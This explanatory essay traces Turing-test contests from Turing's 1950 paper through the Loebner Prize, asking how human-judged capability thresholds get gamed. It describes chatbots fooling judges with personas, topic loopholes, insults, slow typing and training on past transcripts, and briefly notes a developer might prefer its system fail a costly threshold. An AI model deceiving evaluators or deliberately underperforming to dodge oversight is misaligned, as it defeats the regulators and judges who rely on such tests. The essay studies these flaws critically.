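# What Turing-test contests show about capability thresholds that can be gamed

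## What a Turing test is and what a capability threshold does

In a Turing test, a human judge converses by text with hidden partners and must say which of them is human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a way to discuss whether machines can think. Since 1991 people have run it in prize contests, public events and university experiments, and entrants have repeatedly won by exploiting the judges and the rules.

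Suppose a legislature passed a rule that applied to an AI system once the system could pass for human before a panel of judges. The record of more than thirty years of such panels can help the legislature predict what would happen. Such a rule is plausible, because human votes, expert panels and people's reactions already help decide how some AI systems are ranked, paid for or regulated.

### Turing's game and his forecast

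*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A judge puts typed questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y. The man tries to make the judge take him for the woman. The woman tries to help the judge, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't work, since the man can type the same thing. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would guess wrong as often as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

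In a Turing test, the machine is allowed to lie. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer given after about thirty seconds is 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A machine that answered immediately and correctly would reveal that it was a machine.

The numbers that people now attach to the test come from a later passage about what Turing expected to happen. He believed that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning, and so would be wrong at least three times in ten. He also guessed that such a computer would need about a thousand million binary digits of memory, or roughly 125 megabytes.

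Turing's 30 per cent figure was a forecast about the state of computing around the year 2000, not a pass mark. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note this in passing in *Who are you?*, and Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue it at more length in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. The only benchmark in the 1950 paper is the comparison with the game between the man and the woman, which gives no fixed percentage. A program that fooled the judges in 30 per cent of its games would fail if men fooled them in 40 per cent and pass if men fooled them in only 20 per cent, but it would fulfil the forecast in both cases.

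Turing's later remarks fit this reading. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He had expected machines to reach 30 per cent in five minutes by 2000, so he probably did not count that as passing. The organisers of a 2014 event nevertheless used 30 per cent as the pass mark.

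*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) sets out three possible pass marks: the 30 per cent from Turing's forecast, the 50 per cent that would suggest judges cannot tell a program from a person, and the rate at which judges recognise real people as human. A program can meet one of these and miss another in the same experiment, so a rule that only required a system to "pass the Turing test" would omit its most important number, the score needed to pass.

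### The jury of 1952

The radio discussion, which the BBC first broadcast on 14 January 1952, also changed the test by replacing the single judge with a jury. Turing took part with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) quotes the published transcript: "a considerable proportion" of the jury, whose members "should not be expert about machines", must be "taken in by the pretence". Turing gave no figure for "considerable". He added that each jury should judge quite a number of times, and that it should sometimes face a real man so that it could not answer "machine" every time without proper consideration.

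Turing did not explain in the remark itself why he kept experts out, and his readers disagree about the reason. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, thinks Turing saw experts as biased, because someone who can explain how a machine works feels little temptation to call it intelligent and might refuse to be persuaded by any performance. Gonçalves adds that Turing wanted the test to detect a change in public opinion, which specialists might be too close to the subject to notice. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whom Kabbach quotes, gives the simpler reason that computer scientists and psychologists would probably be better at the task than the average person.

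Copeland's reason matters more for anyone who wants to attach consequences to the result. If experts are better at spotting machines, a panel of lay people makes the test easier, and whoever picks the panel partly sets the difficulty. The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a related complaint in 1995. They wrote that the conditions of the 1950 game do not specify the judge, although success depends heavily on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is. Kabbach replies that Turing never meant to rely on one person. On this reading, the "average" judge of the forecast is a statistical figure, obtained by pooling many people's verdicts so that individual quirks cancel out. Pooling answers the worry about a single odd judge, but it does less for the worry that a whole panel lacks some relevant knowledge, because it does not cancel a mistake that most of the judges share.

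### Two formats and what chance means in each

The 1950 game is a three-party test, in which the judge talks to a program and a human at the same time and must decide which is which. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a version in which the judge types to both on a split screen. The hidden human is called the confederate, though some authors write "foil" or "witness", and many call the judge the "interrogator". The 1952 jury version is a two-party test, with only one hidden partner, either a person or a machine.

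Scoring is simpler with three parties. The program's win rate is the share of games in which judges pick it as the human. Judges who guess at random will pick it half the time, so 50 per cent is the chance level. A rate above 50 per cent means that judges find the program more convincing than the real people beside it. A single game provides almost no evidence, because the judge would have to reject one of the hidden partners even if both were human.

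In a two-party test, the share of judges who call the program human is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how trusting or suspicious the judges are. A jury that calls everybody human would give any program a perfect score. The share has to be compared with the rate at which the same jury calls real people human, which is one reason Turing's instruction to mix in real men was a good one.

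The three-party format has its own drawback. Temtsin and colleagues point out that in a five-minute game the judge must divide the time between two partners, and so sees less of the program than in a two-party test of the same length. Turing's 1950 rules set no time limit.

Running only a few games causes a further problem. A program passes at 50 per cent if judges do no better than guessing, but failing to find a difference in a small test is weak evidence that none exists. In an experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, a language model imitated one of the paper's authors in conversation with that author's friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65 per cent. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so the researchers rightly declined to draw a conclusion from it. If the judges had been right in 130 of 200 rounds,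 the percentage would have been the same, but guessing would produce such a result less than once in ten thousand tries. If a rule counted "not distinguishable from chance" as a pass, a developer could improve its odds of passing by holding fewer conversations.

### ELIZA

More games would deal with bad luck, but not with a shared tendency among judges to see a mind where there is none. The standard example of that tendency is ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote between 1964 and 1966, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that key words in the typed sentence trigger rules that break it into pieces, and other rules assemble a reply from the pieces. Given "I am worried about my exams", a program of this kind can match "I am", keep the rest, change "my" to "your"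 and produce "How long have you been worried about your exams?" If it finds no key word, it falls back on a stock phrase such as "Please go on". It contains no information about exams or worry. The best-known script, DOCTOR, gave ELIZA the part of a psychotherapist, which helped a great deal because a therapist can turn a patient's words back as a question without seeming ignorant.

Many users credited the program with understanding anyway. This tendency to readily read intelligence or feeling into a computer's replies is called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum had been interested in it from the start, and had published an article in 1962 on how to make a computer appear intelligent. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he built ELIZA as a platform for research into how people interpret machines, and that its fame as an early AI was nearly the opposite of what he wanted. However, he did call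 his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test", and Gonçalves blames that phrase for much of what followed, because it turned attention from what machines could learn to how easily people could be misled.

Turing anticipated this problem in a 1948 report, quoted by Gonçalves, where he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Some modern experimenters guard against this effect by including ELIZA as a control, since it is a weak system that any attentive judge should recognize as a machine. If judges often mistake ELIZA for a person, a high score for a newer program means little.

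### Thresholds and gaming

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a duty, restriction, payment or other consequence when an AI system reaches it. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, set up a simple one in the early 1990s. He had reportedly earmarked $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994).

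Any threshold needs a way to tell whether a system has reached it, and Loebner's prize did this differently from an older prize that Shieber holds up as a model. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a set figure-of-eight course, which the Gossamer Condor did in 1977. Observers could see whether the aircraft had completed the course without having to judge whether it was really flying. Loebner's prize relied on a human-judgment test, meaning any test whose result consists of people's verdicts, votes or reactions.

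Gaming a test means raising or lowering its result without a matching change in the ability it is meant to measure. PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, played a patient with paranoia. Shieber describes an experiment in which psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. The usual explanation is that paranoid patients often ignore questions and change the subject, so PARRY's failures to understand looked like symptoms. The role lowered the judges' expectations without improving the program's language skills. Temtsin and colleagues mention another tactic, "stealing time", in which a program gives long replies to leave the judge less time for questions.

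Turing's rules do not seem to ban a machine from playing a part, though Gonçalves argues that Turing would have disqualified programs engineered specifically to pass the test. The best evidence for Gonçalves's view is a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a structure its makers had planned beforehand. But in a broadcast a year later, Turing said that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", as IEEE Spectrum reports. The two remarks are consistent if the first concerns how a machine acquires its abilities and the second concerns what it may do during the test.

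Whether a trick counts as gaming also depends on the purpose of the test. A program that hides its ignorance by playing a character distorts the result of a test of intelligence. Temtsin and colleagues also suggest using the imitation game to test how well AI systems can deceive people, and in that test the same trick is part of the ability being measured.

A contest entrant wants to pass because passing brings money and attention, while a developer facing a costly rule may prefer that its system fail, because the rule's duties apply only once the system reaches the capability threshold.

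## The first Loebner contests, 1991 to 1994

The first Loebner contest was held on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Six programs competed, each written to convince the judges that it was a person. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event through the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a research centre in Massachusetts. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was one of the referees and later wrote a long, critical report on the contest.

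The Computer Museum had announced the contest that summer in its newsletter. The announcement, *Turing Test Round One* (1991), quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that any computer able to pass the unrestricted test would be "in every theoretically interesting sense, a thinking thing". No program in Boston faced that test, for which Loebner was reserving his $100,000. The Boston entrants competed for $1,500, and one of them was certain to win it because Loebner had insisted on holding a contest and awarding a prize every year.

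### The rules in Boston

The prize committee spent almost two years planning. Its members saw early on that no program of the time had any chance in Turing's original game, so they changed the rules. Each programmer or confederate chose a single topic for their terminal, and the judges had to stick to that topic. The judges also had to respond naturally, as they would to another person, and could not use "trickery or guile". The committee found both judges and confederates through a newspaper job advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability, then interviewed the applicants to make sure none had special expertise in computer science.

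Each judge ranked all the terminals from least to most human-like, then drew a line in the ranking between those they took for programs and those they took for people. The program with the best average rank won the prize money, and the line had no effect on the result. The committee told the judges that at least two of the terminals were run by people and at least two by programs.

The plan was for six programs and four confederates, with about fifteen minutes for each conversation. On the day, three of the five computers set up for the confederates could not communicate with the judges' room. After almost two hours of attempted repairs, the committee went ahead with only two confederates and cut the conversations to about seven minutes to meet the reporters' deadlines.

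### What the judges decided

On average, the judges ranked the two confederates above all six programs. The best-ranked program belonged to Joseph Weintraub, and its topic was "whimsical conversation".

Five of the ten judges placed Weintraub's program on the human side of their dividing line. Two placed a program about relationship problems there, written by Kenneth Colby, the author of PARRY, and one placed a program that played a seven-year-old there. In total, the judges mistook a program for a human in eight of their sixty verdicts on programs.

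Judges also mistook people for computers. Shieber counted three who made this error about Cynthia Clay, the confederate who talked about Shakespeare. At least one of them thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Epstein counted only two judges who mistook a confederate for a computer. Shieber prints both figures without reconciling them.

If Shieber is right, seven of the ten judges called Clay human and five called Weintraub's program human. With so few judges, this gap means little, because it would appear about half the time even if the judges were equally likely to call either one human. The program also exceeded the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast, although Turing had not imagined judges limited to one topic. If the pass mark had been either Turing's 30 per cent or a score not clearly below a human's, a machine could have been declared to pass for human in 1991, even though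 Shieber reports that computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people.

Some of the errors came from the scoring form, which required judges to classify at least two terminals as human. With four confederates, a judge could mistake one for a program and still meet the requirement without classifying any program as human. With only two, a judge who put Clay among the programs had to put a program among the humans. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the errors. Epstein replied that two judges had ignored the instruction and classified only one terminal as human, and that the rule could have forced a mistake in only two cases. Shieber answered that this was his point, since two cases would be a quarter of all the errors about programs.

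### How "whimsical conversation" won

According to Discover (1992), Weintraub was a computer consultant who ran a small software company in Queens, New York, and the winning program was PC Therapist III. The program relied on ELIZA's methods.

One judge told the program that it had been a long day and was time for some fun, said the weather was unpleasant, and asked for a joke to lift the clouds. The reply began, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." The word "weather" or "clouds" had probably triggered this stock line. The program then wrote "Why do you need to tell me" and repeated the judge's remark about being ready for fun, changing "I" to "you". When the judge complained that the terminal was being difficult and added "aren't you?", the same kind of pronoun swap produced "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?"

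That sentence would be an obvious failure in a conversation about burgundy, but in a whimsical conversation it could pass for a joke. Shieber points out that whimsy is a style of conversation, not a topic, and calls the entry unfalsifiable because nonsense was what it was supposed to produce. The program also occasionally produced a suggestive reply by luck, which a judge could take as a sign of a real person. Shieber disliked almost everything else about the contest, but he thought Weintraub had found a loophole, exploited it elegantly and deserved to win.

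### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after the program that Colby's group at Stanford had written twenty years earlier to imitate a paranoid patient. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how PARRY checked each typed sentence for patterns that the group had classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It then adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a prepared reply to match. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it could ask what the interviewer meant or change the subject.

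In the experiment, eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype. The researchers did not tell them that one of the two was a program, in order "to avoid the asking of irrelevant questions", so the interviewers had no reason to ask questions that might expose a machine. PARRY also had hidden help from an assistant, who corrected the interviewers' spelling mistakes before their messages reached the program, because small errors could confuse it. Colby describes this help in a draft book chapter, *Validation* (1974).

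The researchers then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They repeated the exercise with 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, on the theory that computer scientists would recognize a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Both results were close to chance. But neither group could ask its own questions, and Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if people expert in both fields conducted the interviews themselves.

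Colby's group also ran a check that the Boston organisers should have copied. They built RANDOM-PARRY, which picked from PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the group sent the transcripts, paired with real patients' interviews, to 200 more. Of the 69 who answered, 34 correctly identified the patient, about half, so even random replies had passed. *Validation* concludes that when a poor model passes a test, the test is probably weak.

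The psychiatrists did notice a difference when the researchers asked them to rate the replies from 0 to 9 for "thought disorder". On average, they gave real patients 2.99, PARRY 3.78 and RANDOM-PARRY 5.94 (Colby, 1975, *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*). The ratings therefore picked up differences that a simple choice between human and machine had missed. Colby concluded that the simple choice is not a stringent test, because nobody has worked out what human behaviour over a teletype looks like and so "almost anything is accepted as being human".

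Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had made the same complaint as a joke in 1974. In a passage that Shieber quotes, he announced a model of "infantile autism" that never responded, supposedly just like a patient, and that ran on a plain typewriter with no computer attached.

### What the rules hid from the judges

The Boston committee had weakened the test to give the programs a realistic chance, but every concession also took away one of the judges' ways of identifying a program.

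The topic rule stopped judges from checking whether a partner knew anything outside the topic. It was also hard to apply. A judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees standing behind her worried whether the question was still about Shakespeare. Clay answered "His brooding" and went back to the plays.

Shieber argues that the topic rule did not make the programmers' real job easier. Computers could already do a task such as withdrawing money from an account, but a free conversation about a topic such as finance still needs nearly everything that any free conversation needs. The rule therefore helped programmers hide a program's lack of understanding much more than it helped them build one that really understood a topic such as burgundy.

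The ban on trickery did more damage. When the referees and the committee tried to work out what it meant, one suggestion was to allow anything you might say to a stranger sitting next to you on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, "Are there any zoos in Washington?" would be acceptable and "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" would not. A question about marmosets would be odd, unless it concerned marmosets in the Washington zoo. Unfortunately, a program is least likely to have prepared answers to odd questions.

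Weintraub, who wrote the winning program, couldn't readily think of a way to unmask it within the rules. When Shieber asked him how at the press conference after the contest, he suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it word for word. Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade.

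Dennett had warned about this problem in a 1985 essay that Shieber quotes. He wrote that people commonly misuse the Turing test by tacitly limiting what judges may ask, which often leads them to overestimate existing programs drastically. He later chaired the committee that ran the contest.

The judges had tried ELIZA during their job interviews, and more than one said afterwards that the Boston programs were disappointing by comparison. Half of the judges still took Weintraub's program for a person. Their inexperience probably mattered less than being unable to test their suspicions and having only seven minutes to notice a pattern of repeated phrases.

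### Shieber's two conditions for a prize

Shieber's larger complaint was that the contest should not have existed. He argued that a technology prize works only if its purpose is clear and its task lies just beyond what current technology can do. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight met both conditions. Nobody was actively building such aircraft when Kremer offered the prize, which was meant to change that. The underlying science, such as aerodynamics and the study of materials, was already well understood. By the time the Gossamer Condor won, several other teams were flying substantial distances.

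A prize offered too early has no such effect. In 1912 a flight of one metre at a height of ten centimetres won a French prize for human-powered flight. Around that time a Paris newspaper offered another prize for a non-stop flight to Versailles and back, but nobody ever won it.

Shieber illustrates what an annual contest adds to this problem by imagining a prize, founded in 1492, for the year's highest human-powered flight. Someone with big springs on their shoes wins the first round. A year is too short to invent the wing, so every later entrant builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress. Shieber aimed this at Epstein, who had said the Boston contest taught him how little progress there had been in the twenty-five years since ELIZA. Shieber argued that the field had advanced a good deal, in ways that a contest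 of this kind could not detect.

Shieber thought that any behavioural test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward tricks, whether or not it used human judges. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored regular tests of language software with narrow tasks and measurable scores, and entrants in those had also drifted towards keyword-spotting and other shortcuts. He proposed occasional awards for important research instead, decided by a committee of eminent thinkers after specialists had checked the results. The committee would still rely on human judgment, but it would have technical help and could look at how a result had been achieved.

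### The organisers' defence

Epstein told The Guardian in 1991 that the organisers had changed the test "as Turing would have if he were alive". He had a point about the choice of judges, since the jury Turing described in a 1952 broadcast also excluded experts on machines. The limits on questions are harder to defend, because Turing spoke in the same broadcast of a test with no questions barred.

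Dennett defended the contest on different grounds. He told Shieber that it would teach people little about AI for a long time but might teach them something about social psychology. Shieber objected that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment, so firm conclusions about psychology were unlikely. Dennett still held much the same view in his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), where he calls the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test but says that it brought important and unexpected observations to light. The mistake about Clay seems a fair example, since few people would have guessed that knowing a subject well could make someone look like a machine.

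Loebner's reply to Shieber, *Why a Loebner Prize*, gives three purposes for the prize. Loebner wanted to develop the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades but never held, and to advance AI and measure its progress. The prize was also a social experiment. Loebner, a sociologist by training, wanted to see whether one person's small effort could prompt a whole field to act.

Loebner also used the argument about springs in the contest's favor. He argued that an annual contest would give programmers time for long-term work while still letting them win something along the way. Weak early winners were no embarrassment, in his view, because their faults would encourage others to enter. He added that research on springs might be useful in itself. Mozart complained of a sore backside after travelling to Vienna by mail coach in 1781, and Loebner suggested that an early craze for flying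 on springs might have given the coach better suspension.

This is a reasonable defence of research that wanders from its goal, but it is less convincing about incentives. Loebner meant to encourage contestants when he wrote that each competes against the other entrants and not against "someone's idea of the perfect program". It also meant that a programmer with a working trick had no reason to give it up until another entrant had a better one.

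### Weintraub's next two wins, and Whalen's

The second contest, in December 1992, attracted three programs, down from six. Weintraub won again with the same strategy, on the topic "men vs. women". In a postscript to his report, Shieber wrote that "bigger springs had prevailed."

The third contest took place in San Diego in December 1993, with eight journalists as judges. Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1994), whose editor was one of the judges, printed parts of the conversations. Five people and three programs took part, and each judge had a ten-minute and an eight-minute conversation with each terminal. Weintraub won for the third time, now with the topic "liberal or conservative". When a judge claimed to be a "coat and tie" liberal, the program repeated the phrase and called liberals wimps. When the judge asked seriously whether conservatives care about people, it answered with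 an old joke about a liberal who had been mugged. The judge complained that this was trite and did not answer the question. But people who argue about politics often dodge questions and insult each other, so the topic made such replies somewhat less suspicious, as whimsy had.

The second-place program's topic was "bad marriage". When a judge asked how many times it had been married, it evaded the question by replying that the contest's rules did not allow it to say anything personal. It then said that it was a psychoanalyst and that the judge was on the couch, which let it answer questions with more questions, as ELIZA had done in the role of a therapist.

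The longer conversations may have helped the judges identify the programs. Education Week mentions only two cases in which a judge rated a person as less human than Weintraub's entry. The judges were worse at identifying the people. Two of them mistook the confederate who discussed martial arts for software, and five of the eight mistook the confederate who discussed abortion. This person had claimed to be pro-life, then pro-choice, and finally admitted to deceiving the judge out of love for a good argument.

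In any test that compares a program with real people, a confederate who misleads the judges lowers the standard for the program. The contest rules did little to prevent this. Only three of the eight judges recognised the abortion confederate as human, so a program would have needed just three votes to do as well. The writer Charles Platt was a confederate at the fourth contest, in 1994. In his article about the day, he describes himself and the other confederates as working with Epstein "to fool the judges". He may have meant it lightly, but in Turing's game the honest player is supposed to help the judge.

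By then, Platt reports, the $100,000 prize required a program to fool ten judges during three hours of unrestricted conversation. No program in these years came close to meeting this requirement, the contests' one real capability threshold. Tricks won only the smaller annual prize, which went to the best program however poor it was, and was worth $2,000 by 1994. Thomas Whalen, a Canadian researcher, won it that year, in the last contest before the organisers dropped the limit on topics.

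## The Loebner Prize without topic limits, 1995 to 2019

From 1995, judges in the Loebner contest could talk about anything they liked. The contest ran every year until 2019, each time awarding a small prize to the most human-like program. Loebner reserved two larger prizes, of $25,000 and $100,000, for a program that judges could not tell from a person, but no program won either. The organisers kept changing the rules, and the table lists the main changes.

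| Year | Change | Problem behind it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Judges may raise any topic and ask trick questions | Topic limits had protected weak programs | Programs did much worse, and entrants prepared replies to trick questions |
| 2004 | More than 20 minutes with a program and a person side by side, up from five minutes with one partner in 2003 | Short chats with no human alongside gave judges little to go on | The best scores for programs fell between 2004 and 2006 |
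| 2007 | Loebner puts simple screening questions to the entries | He wanted to see what the programs could do | Programs with stores of everyday facts gained an advantage in later qualifying rounds |
| 2008 | Five minutes per pair, web-based entries, and a preliminary round with over 100 judges | The organisers thought programs were not ready for long tests, and wanted more entrants and more ordinary judges | Thirteen programs entered, and one fooled three of twelve judges in the final |
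| 2010 | 25 minutes per pair | Critics had called five minutes too short | One program fooled one judge in 2010, and none did in 2011 |
| 2017 | Programs send whole messages instead of single characters | The old software was awkward for judges and entrants | Entrants no longer had to imitate typing, and no program fooled a judge |
| 2019 | The public votes on programs it knows to be programs, with no confederates | The organisers made the contest part of a public outreach event | Mitsuku won for the fifth time, and the contest did not return |

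### Free topics

The topic rule had kept judges from asking the odd questions that programs handled worst. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reports that without the rule, programs did considerably worse in 1995 than in earlier years. Jason Hutchens wrote the paper shortly before the 1996 contest, which he won. He adds that all the 1995 judges worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists, and so knew how to trip up a program. Because both changes came in the same year, it is hard to know how much each contributed to the drop.

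Thomas Whalen, the 1994 winner, had a program that answered questions about a single subject. Without topic limits, he needed another way to keep the conversation narrow. He invented a cleaner who knew nothing of books or newspapers because of poor reading skills, and who missed evening television because of night shifts. The cleaner was about to lose a job over a stolen radio, and Whalen hoped that judges would ask about it. When they did, the program answered well. But when the cleaner complained of a bad stomach and a judge asked "are you taking pepto?", a stomach medicine, the program replied, "Of course not. I never stole nothing in my life." It had apparently matched "taking" with stealing.

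Whalen lost to Joseph Weintraub, who won for the fourth time with his ELIZA-style program. Whalen said, in an account Hutchens summarises, that the judges preferred their own topics to any the program offered. They also liked irrelevant replies better than "I don't know". They agreed that his program had the clearest personality but gave it no credit for intelligence. A persona could explain a program's ignorance, but it couldn't keep judges on the subjects its author had prepared.

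### How Hutchens cheated

Hutchens wanted to win the contest with one month's work to show that it was badly designed. He gave himself from 1 to 29 February 1996 and began by getting the transcripts of every earlier contest. He learned from them that most of the judges' questions began with words like "what" or "where", that longer replies seemed more human than curt ones, and that the biggest giveaway was a program repeating itself word for word. He also read the article by Charles Platt, the confederate from 1994, who thought he had seemed human because he was irritable and rude.

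Hutchens's program, HeX, took the judge's sentences one at a time and tried several ways of answering, in this order:

1. It looked for key words and searched a database for a stored reply that it had not used yet.
2. If it found none, it checked whether the sentence was a familiar trick, such as a sum or a nonsense word, and answered with a prepared joke.
3. Next it called MegaHAL, Hutchens's other program, which strings words together at random. It kept the result only if this met certain conditions, such as containing at least two key words.
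4. If that failed, it cut a phrase out of the judge's sentence and put it into one of several hundred templates. "What is a glooble?" became "I don't know what a glooble is".
5. As a last resort, it accused the judge of bad grammar or used whatever MegaHAL produced.

MegaHAL chose each word based on the two before it. If "sat" often followed "the cat" in its training text, it would often write "sat" after "the cat". Hutchens trained it on transcripts of earlier Loebner contests, which he admitted was devious.

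HeX also sometimes changed the subject, always to a topic for which Hutchens had stored replies. When a judge in his sample conversation asked what it did for a living, it refused to say, and when the judge asked why, it answered, "Does there have to be a reason?" A person teasing a stranger might say the same, and the reply requires no knowledge of jobs or reasons.

Judges could watch each message appear as the sender typed it, so Hutchens had to make his program imitate human typing speed, pauses for thought and typing mistakes. He objected because in Turing's game only the words are supposed to count. An earlier entrant had exploited the display with a program that typed so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions.

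Hutchens called his entries "glorious hacks". HeX beat programs that others had been developing for years, mainly because of how it handled sentences it could not understand. Every step in the list after the first is a way to hide that the program has no answer.

Rudeness also had a technical advantage, as the writer Brian Christian (2011) explains in the article *Mind vs. Machine*. His example is MGonz, a program by Mark Humphrys that fell back on insults where ELIZA would have used a therapist's stock phrases. An argument, as *Mind vs. Machine* puts it, is "stateless", because after the opening remark each insult answers only the insult before it. A program can therefore keep up a quarrel without remembering anything that was said earlier. Friendly conversation is harder to fake, because people refer back to things. Christian once chatted with a program that claimed to be "happily married"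 and later to be "still looking for love", he writes in Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?*

### Minsky's $100

In 1995 Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and end an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign", as Salon's *Artificial stupidity* recounts. Loebner replied that he would stop only when a program won the gold medal, which came with the $100,000. Minsky would then owe the winner $100, so Loebner announced that Minsky was a co-sponsor.

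The joke didn't answer Minsky's complaint, but Salon offers a better defence. Leading AI researchers had once predicted they would solve artificial intelligence within a decade, and each contest showed how wrong they had been. Shieber's objection still holds, since a contest won by tricks is a poor measure of progress. But a failure can still be informative, because a program that cannot fool judges under lenient rules would almost certainly fail under strict ones.

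Hutchens thought the contest would never attract a serious entry and would remain a yearly show for the media. He planned to enter again anyway, for "the fame and fortune".

Salon also reports that Daniel Dennett and his prize committee had tried to get Loebner to change the contest along the lines Shieber suggested, and resigned together when he refused. After that the contest moved from host to host and depended heavily on whoever was running it that year. The Science Museum in London agreed to hold it for 44 years but withdrew after one. In 2002 the organisers changed the venue so late that most entrants did not learn where the contest was until it was over.

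### How much time a judge needs

Turing had expected that by about 2000 judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. When Dartmouth College in New Hampshire hosted the contest in January 2000, judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). One question that worked well was what the letter "M" looks like upside down. A person can picture the answer, and it was unlikely to be in a program's database.

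Tripling the time therefore raised the judges' accuracy by only two percentage points. Judges probably recognized these programs so early that ten more minutes made little difference. A longer conversation should matter more when a program can get through the opening questions undetected.

Later contests are harder to interpret. In 2003 each judge talked to one partner at a time for five minutes, and one judge rated the winning program "probably a human". From 2004 to 2007 judges had more than 20 minutes with a program and a person side by side. *2008 Loebner Prize* (Shah, 2009) reports that the highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. The change of format can't explain this fall, because the 2004 and 2006 contests both used the longer format. Huma Shah, who helped to organise the 2006 and 2008 contests, nevertheless attributes the fall to the move away from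 short, one-to-one conversations. Each program faced only four tests a year, and the top score depended on a single generous judge.

The display also changed in 2006, when Loebner introduced software that sent each character separately, though judges had already been able to watch the typing ten years earlier. The 2008 organisers sent whole messages instead. Later contests went back to single characters until 2017, when new software sent whole messages again. Programs then no longer needed to fake typing errors and could no longer use up a judge's time by typing slowly.

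### Elbot and the twelve judges

Shah and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, ran the 2008 contest at the University of Reading. They thought programs were not ready to be compared with a human for 20 minutes, so they cut the time to five minutes per pair, the length Turing used in his forecast. They also opened the contest to web-based programs. Over a hundred experts and non-experts, aged 8 to 64, then chose six finalists from thirteen entries. One of the six did not compete because the organisers could not set it up in time, according to a news report on IOL.

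In the final, Fred Roberts's program Elbot fooled three of its twelve judges. A fourth vote would have put it past the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. With only twelve judges, one vote either way is very little evidence of what a program can do. A program that fools a quarter of judges on average would fool four or more in about a third of contests this size. If a rule had taken effect at 30 per cent, luck could easily have decided whether it applied to Elbot.

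Roberts, who built Elbot, said of its conversation, "I don't think it's anything like thought," and compared it to a magic trick that stops being magic once you know how it works. *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* (Strickland, 2008) quotes him along with Will Pavia, a Times journalist whom another program fooled. That program's creator later showed Pavia the files behind its performance, including one on the novelist Kurt Vonnegut and a list of plausible remarks about the rapper Eminem.

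That program was Eugene Goostman, the runner-up. Shah reports that the human confederate it competed against was not a native English speaker, and that the judge mistook this person for the machine. The vote for the program therefore depended partly on how the confederate came across.

### The philosophers' questions

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and two colleagues were among the judges in Reading and came away unimpressed. In *Turing's Imitation Game*, Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009) point out that five minutes for two partners left about two and a half minutes for each, but they thought one or two good questions were enough. Floridi opened with "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" The hidden human, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, objected that the test did not allow hand-holding. The program Jabberwacky began its reply with "We live in eternity."

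They blamed the judges for the programs' few successes. Some had asked "are you a computer?" or "do you believe in God?", and a judge learns nothing from a yes or a no to either. "What do you do for a living?" was little better, because a programmer can store an answer in advance. In their view, a partner can answer a good question only by understanding it, and the answer shifts the judge's opinion as much as possible.

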